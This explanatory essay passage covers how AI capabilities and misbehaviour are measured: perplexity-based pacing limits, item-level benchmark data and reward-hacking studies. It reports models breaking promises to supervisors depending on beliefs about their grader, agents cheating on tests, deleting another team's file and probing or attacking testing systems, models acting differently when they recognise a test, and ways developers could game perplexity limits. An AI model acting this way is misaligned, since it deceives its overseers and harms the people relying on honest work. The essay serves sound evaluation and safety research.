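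Pachocki mainly argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly harness what pretraining has produced. If so, perplexity should track the raw ability that everything else draws on. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70.

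Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also wants companies to pace development. He called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own curve. But he objected to using loss as the basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

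His best evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces. The index here is Anthropic's internal version, which uses many private benchmarks. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, it isn't directly comparable with the public version.

| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
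| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against a loss below 0.90 would have allowed o3, the most capable of the four, and blocked GPT-4.5, which was less capable than o1. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between came from other kinds of training.

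In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, Epoch's index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as it did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect might well be smaller, because companies would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict. Kaplan warned that this shift could make development riskier by increasing reliance on reinforcement learning.

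Kaplan's other objection was that developers can change the number through how they train and test a model. To stay within a limit, a company would want its perplexity to look high, which is easy to arrange. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives Z a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. More subtly, a developer could raise a model's log-perplexity from 0.76 to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's, by making it give the correct token a probability of one in a million once in every hundred tokens. Auditors would probably notice a missing letter, but they might not agree on whether an unusual choice of training data counts as cheating.

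Pachocki had anticipated some of this. He proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan's table is therefore strong evidence against a limit on perplexity alone, which Pachocki hadn't proposed. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, though they worry that companies would keep discovering better methods and could use them all at once if the cap were lifted. They think an incomplete limit would provide more time, and companies could improve the standard later.

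Anthropic wants to track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If companies adopt several measures, they should set a separate limit on each instead of averaging them. With an average, a model dangerously good at evading monitoring could stay under the limit because its other results were low. Separate limits have the same drawback as a minimum, though. The more measurements a company takes, the more likely noise alone is to push one over its limit.

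## Finding the conditions under which an AI system succeeds or misbehaves

Several separate measurements show more than a single index does, but each is still an average over tasks and circumstances. Bernard would have wanted to know in which circumstances a model fails, and he would have tried to find out by changing one circumstance at a time. This method works much better on AI systems than it did on his dogs, because a researcher can start a thousand copies of a model from exactly the same state and give half of them a different instruction. The copies don't differ in fatigue, and none has a record of earlier tests unless someone supplies it.

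Unlike a medical trial, a test of an AI model can also show how many cases a change helps and how many it harms, because the model can answer the same question with and without a new instruction. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, comparing the two answers to each question shows whether the instruction corrected 10 answers in 100 and made none wrong, or corrected 30 and made 20 wrong. If the answers vary from run to run, researchers need to run each question several times to distinguish the instruction's effect from chance.

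### When the same settings give different answers

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random. Researchers can switch off the randomness, but the answers may still change from run to run, as GPT-4.1's verdicts did in Yorke's judging experiment.

Rounding is one reason a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. If you keep only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if you add the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A company's computers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then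 be different too.

Bernard's principle still holds in this case, because one condition, how busy the computers were, did differ. But someone testing the model from outside can't see or control it, so in practice researchers compare rates over many runs instead of single answers.

A more common obstacle is that published results leave out the settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or how random the model's choices were. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 52% of cases. As with Magendie and Longet, conflicting reports may both be accurate, but without a record of the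 settings it is hard to find out which difference between the tests mattered.

### Keeping the mark for every item

The easiest way to look for the conditions under which an AI system succeeds or misbehaves is to keep its score on each test item as well as the total. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, argue that everyone who publishes benchmark results should release these item scores. They built an archive called OpenEval, which holds 10 million responses to 155,000 items, or about 65 per item.

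An earlier paper, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examines such data using a measure from educational testing called discrimination. An item's discrimination is the correlation, across models, between the mark on that item and the score on all the other items. A good item should have a clearly positive correlation, because models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better on it.

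The researchers applied this to 66 models and 567 questions from MMLU. One question had a correlation of 0.84. Another had −0.45, so the models that did well on the rest of the test tended to get it wrong. That question may be ambiguous, or its answer key may be wrong, but either way a model's total score goes up if it matches the key. A third question had −0.07, which could easily be chance. With 66 unrelated models, a question that had nothing to do with ability would typically have a correlation of about 0.12, positive or negative. Chance would rarely produce −0.45 even among 567 questions, although this calculation slightly understates how often it would, because models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes.

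MMLU-Pro, a harder, expert-reviewed successor, had far fewer questions with low or negative correlations, but some remained. Many of its questions had also become easy for the 72 newer models tested on it.

Jiang and colleagues got their most striking result on a simple test of deduction. The items state facts, such as that mice are afraid of wolves and that Winona is a mouse, and then ask what Winona is afraid of. Grouping about 1,000 items by which models got them right produced three groups. One contained 326 of the 332 items whose answer was "wolf" and only three other items. Another consisted of the 240 items whose answer was "sheep". The third contained nearly all the items whose answer was "mouse" or "cat".

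If the test measured only deduction, the name of the animal shouldn't matter. The groups suggest that models differed partly in which animals they tended to name. A model that always answered "wolf" would get about a third of the items right without deducing anything, and its total score wouldn't show this. But the groups are only a clue, because a model can favour wolves and still be able to reason. To test this directly, one could swap the animals' names without changing the logic and see whether the scores change.

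Item-level data can also show that people have divided a benchmark in the wrong way. MMLU-Pro sorts its questions by subject, but the main differences between models seemed to depend on the kind of thinking a question required, such as calculating in several steps, recalling facts or judging a case. Two physics questions could differ greatly in this respect, so a model's physics score may be an average over quite different skills. The labels for these kinds of thinking are tentative, since GPT-5 proposed them after seeing the most typical questions and the researchers then revised them.

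The usual objection to publishing items is that developers may train their models on them, deliberately or not. Jiang and colleagues answer that open data would help outsiders detect this. That is probably true, but detecting a leak doesn't make the test usable again. A compromise would be to publish the marks and keep the questions private. Outsiders could find the question with a correlation of −0.45 from the marks alone, but they would need to see the answers to explain the three groups of animal items.

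### Matching a model's abilities to a task's demands

A model's scores on old test items help predict its success on a new task only if you know what the items and the task have in common. One approach is to describe the items and the task by the abilities they require, work out which of those abilities the model has, and predict its success from that.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that any such prediction needs a theory of capability, an explicit account of what it is to be good at a task and how that produces right answers. People who report an average score also rely on a theory, though they seldom state it. They assume that every item is equally informative and every error is random, much as the astronomers did with their observations. Jo and Wilson object that a model's errors shift systematically with the wording, the settings and the surrounding text, so they need not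 cancel out.

Among several theories from educational testing, the simplest one based on separate abilities is the cognitive diagnostic model. It lists the abilities each item requires and treats a test-taker as either having or lacking each one. Someone with all the required abilities answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip. Anyone else answers correctly with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess.

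Suppose a multiple-choice benchmark has 50 items that require only reading, 30 that also require arithmetic, and 20 that require reading, arithmetic and interpreting diagrams. Let *s* be 5% and *g* 25%. A model that can read and do arithmetic but can't interpret diagrams should get 95% of the first 80 items right and 25% of the last 20, for a total of 81%. It should score 95% on a new set of word problems without diagrams and 25% on a set of wiring diagrams. A user who knew only the total would probably expect about 81% on both.

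To find out whether a model has an ability, you compare how likely its test results would be with the ability and without it. If a model gets six of ten diagram questions right, the chance of that result is about 0.1% with the ability and 1.6% without it. The result is about 17 times more likely without the ability, but neither explanation fits well, because a model with the ability would be expected to get nine or ten right, and a model without it two or three. The model may be able to read bar charts but not circuit diagrams. "Interpreting diagrams" would then be an average over two abilities, and the list of abilities would need another entry.

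The chance of success also depends on how the abilities combine. The calculation above assumes that an item requires all the abilities on its list, but some problems can be solved in more than one way. If an equation can be solved either by algebra or by writing a program that tries every value, a model needs only one of the two abilities. A model that can only write programs would have a 25% chance of success if the item required both abilities and a 95% chance if either were enough.

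Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is best, and they ask researchers to state which one they are using. A list of abilities is easy to invent and can sound convincing even if it is wrong. The obvious test is to use the list to predict scores on tasks that weren't used to create it, and to check whether those predictions are more accurate than ones based on the total score.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

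Scores on individual test items can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same scores. A model that reports honestly in every test may be doing what its developers want, or it may be doing whatever it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, for example during training. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

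*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

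Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
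|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. Averaging the two columns would give 32% for the early version and 48% for the late one, which looks like a moderate rise in dishonesty. These averages hide the main change, which is how much the late version's honesty depended on the information about the grader in its documents.

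This is a comparative experiment of the kind Bernard recommended. It needed both copies for the reason he gave, because training on documents has side effects, as surgery does. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than it had before the training, probably because all the documents discussed honesty at length. If the researchers had compared only the first copy with the original model, they might have concluded that a model becomes more honest when it learns that dishonesty is rewarded.

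The documents also had to describe two parties with conflicting wishes. In preliminary experiments they described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that the other parties agreed. When the documents described an EU law requiring a certain style of code, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership wanted that style too.

The late version might simply have learned more from the documents. To check this, the researchers set up conflicts between every pair of four sources of instructions: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The conflicts were over harmless matters of style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader's preference more strongly. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so getting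 better at learning from documents in general can't explain the trend.

The method was also mostly right in cases where the researchers already knew the answer. They trained one version of an open model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right party on all four tests for the grader and leadership versions, but on only one test for the users version. Redwood Research had trained two other models in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks, and sensitivity to the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

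Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and on two of their four main tests the trend was weaker and less certain. They had to adjust the documents and the training a lot before the method worked reliably. Finding nothing in a new model might mean only that the documents hadn't changed its beliefs. The training may also have changed the copies in unintended ways. The results are good evidence that this model's honesty came to depend on its beliefs about the grader, but they don't show how far the same is true of released models, which also go through safety training.

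### What one cheating rate covers

Reward hacking is cheating to satisfy a grader. The security company Gray Swan now publishes reward hacking rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself with software tools, and its rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

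A gap that large is useful to anyone choosing between those two models for work similar to the test scenarios. Smaller gaps are less reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could easily swap ranks with the models next to it in a repeat of the test.

The rate also doesn't show where the cheating happened. Suppose two models each cheat in 4% of runs, spread evenly across 25 scenarios. The first always cheats in one scenario and never in the others, while the second has a 4% chance of cheating in every scenario. If you run one scenario 50 times, the first model will cheat every time or never, depending on the scenario, while the second has an 87% chance of cheating at least once (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). You could prevent the first model from cheating by keeping it away from one kind of work, but you would have to check everything the second model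 does.

Gray Swan also publishes its data by environment, so users can check the settings closest to their own. But according to Faisal, each variant of a scenario was run only five times. Even a model that cheats in 45% of runs has a 5% chance of not cheating in any of five. A clean record in one scenario is therefore weak evidence, and partial pooling with similar scenarios would give a better estimate.

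The single rate also combines different acts. An agent may tamper with the program that scores it or cross a boundary unrelated to scoring. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the kind of cheating varied widely from model to model in the institute's own cybersecurity tests. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers outside the test or probed the testing software for the answer. A company whose agents have no internet access can worry less about online searches, but a single rate doesn't show what share of a model's cheating they make up.

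### Instructions and neighbours

Instructions can greatly change how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% honestly. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and set automatic failure as the penalty for cheating, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

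Cheating rose in four models, but this is weaker evidence than the overall fall. Each model tried each exercise once under each set of instructions, so one extra case of cheating raises a model's rate by more than four points, and a few of the 22 models could get worse by chance. The remaining cheating (8.5%) also differed in kind, shifting from searching the web towards probing the testing system.

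An agent's behavior can also depend on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. In some experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". The effect carried over to a new problem where no teammates' work was shown. Of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had earlier seen an empty record.

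In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments that changed only the label, because neighbours may cheat for a shared reason.

When agents copy one another's cheating, it is risky to plan from the cheating rate of agents working alone. If 256 independent agents each have a 2% chance of cheating, you can expect about five to cheat and will rarely see more than ten. If the agents can see one another's work, their choices may not be independent, and one agent's cheating may lead dozens of others to cheat.

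### Conditions nobody thought to test

Changing one condition at a time can miss behavior that requires a combination of conditions. Suppose a model cheats only when a task is impossible and it can also read the scoring program. A researcher who starts with a solvable task and a hidden scoring program, then changes either condition alone, will see no cheating. Removing bricks one at a time has the same limitation with Bernard's column, which stands when any one brick is missing.

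A partial solution is to change many conditions at once, at random. If a separate coin toss decides whether each of 20 conditions is present in each run, any two will both be present in about 250 of 1,000 runs, so the same runs can be used to test all 190 pairs. Chance alone would make about ten pairs look significant at the usual one-in-20 level, so, as with Cournot's births, the promising pairs need another test on new data. New data is much easier to get from a model than from patients. But any six of the conditions would all be present in only about 16 runs, and the method can't find a condition that isn't among the 20.

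AISI came across one such condition by accident. Its staff had set up a hacking exercise incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Properly working exercises would not have shown how the model behaves when no honest solution exists.

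Random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a model fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million daily requests. Testers can find such failures with far fewer runs if they know which condition triggers them. If a model always fails in one situation that occurs once in 10,000 requests, a single test of that situation will reveal the failure, whereas 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it.

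Researchers can also plant opportunities to misbehave instead of waiting for them. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added shortcuts to coding tasks and made their use automatically detectable. Efroni then varied how much the instructions revealed about the shortcut to test whether a warning also prevents kinds of cheating that its author didn't foresee.

Tests can mislead even if they cover the right conditions, because those conditions may occur in different proportions in actual use. Suppose a model cheats on 2% of ordinary tasks and 40% of impossible ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a cheating rate of 21%, but a company where only 5% of tasks are impossible should expect 3.9%. You can correct for the mix, as with the two kidney-stone treatments, but only if you know the separate rates and they stay the same outside the test.

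A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that identified a choice between the grader and the user as a test and chose accordingly. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt. Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards can't replace monitoring it. In AISI's experiments, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

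User reports can point to conditions that the tests left out. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that people described online, mostly without independent confirmation. A language model sorted them into overlapping types, labelling 6% as reward hacking, 43% as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions. These shares depend on what people choose to report, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so the collection can't provide a failure rate. But a researcher can recreate the circumstances of a reported incident and change them one at a time.
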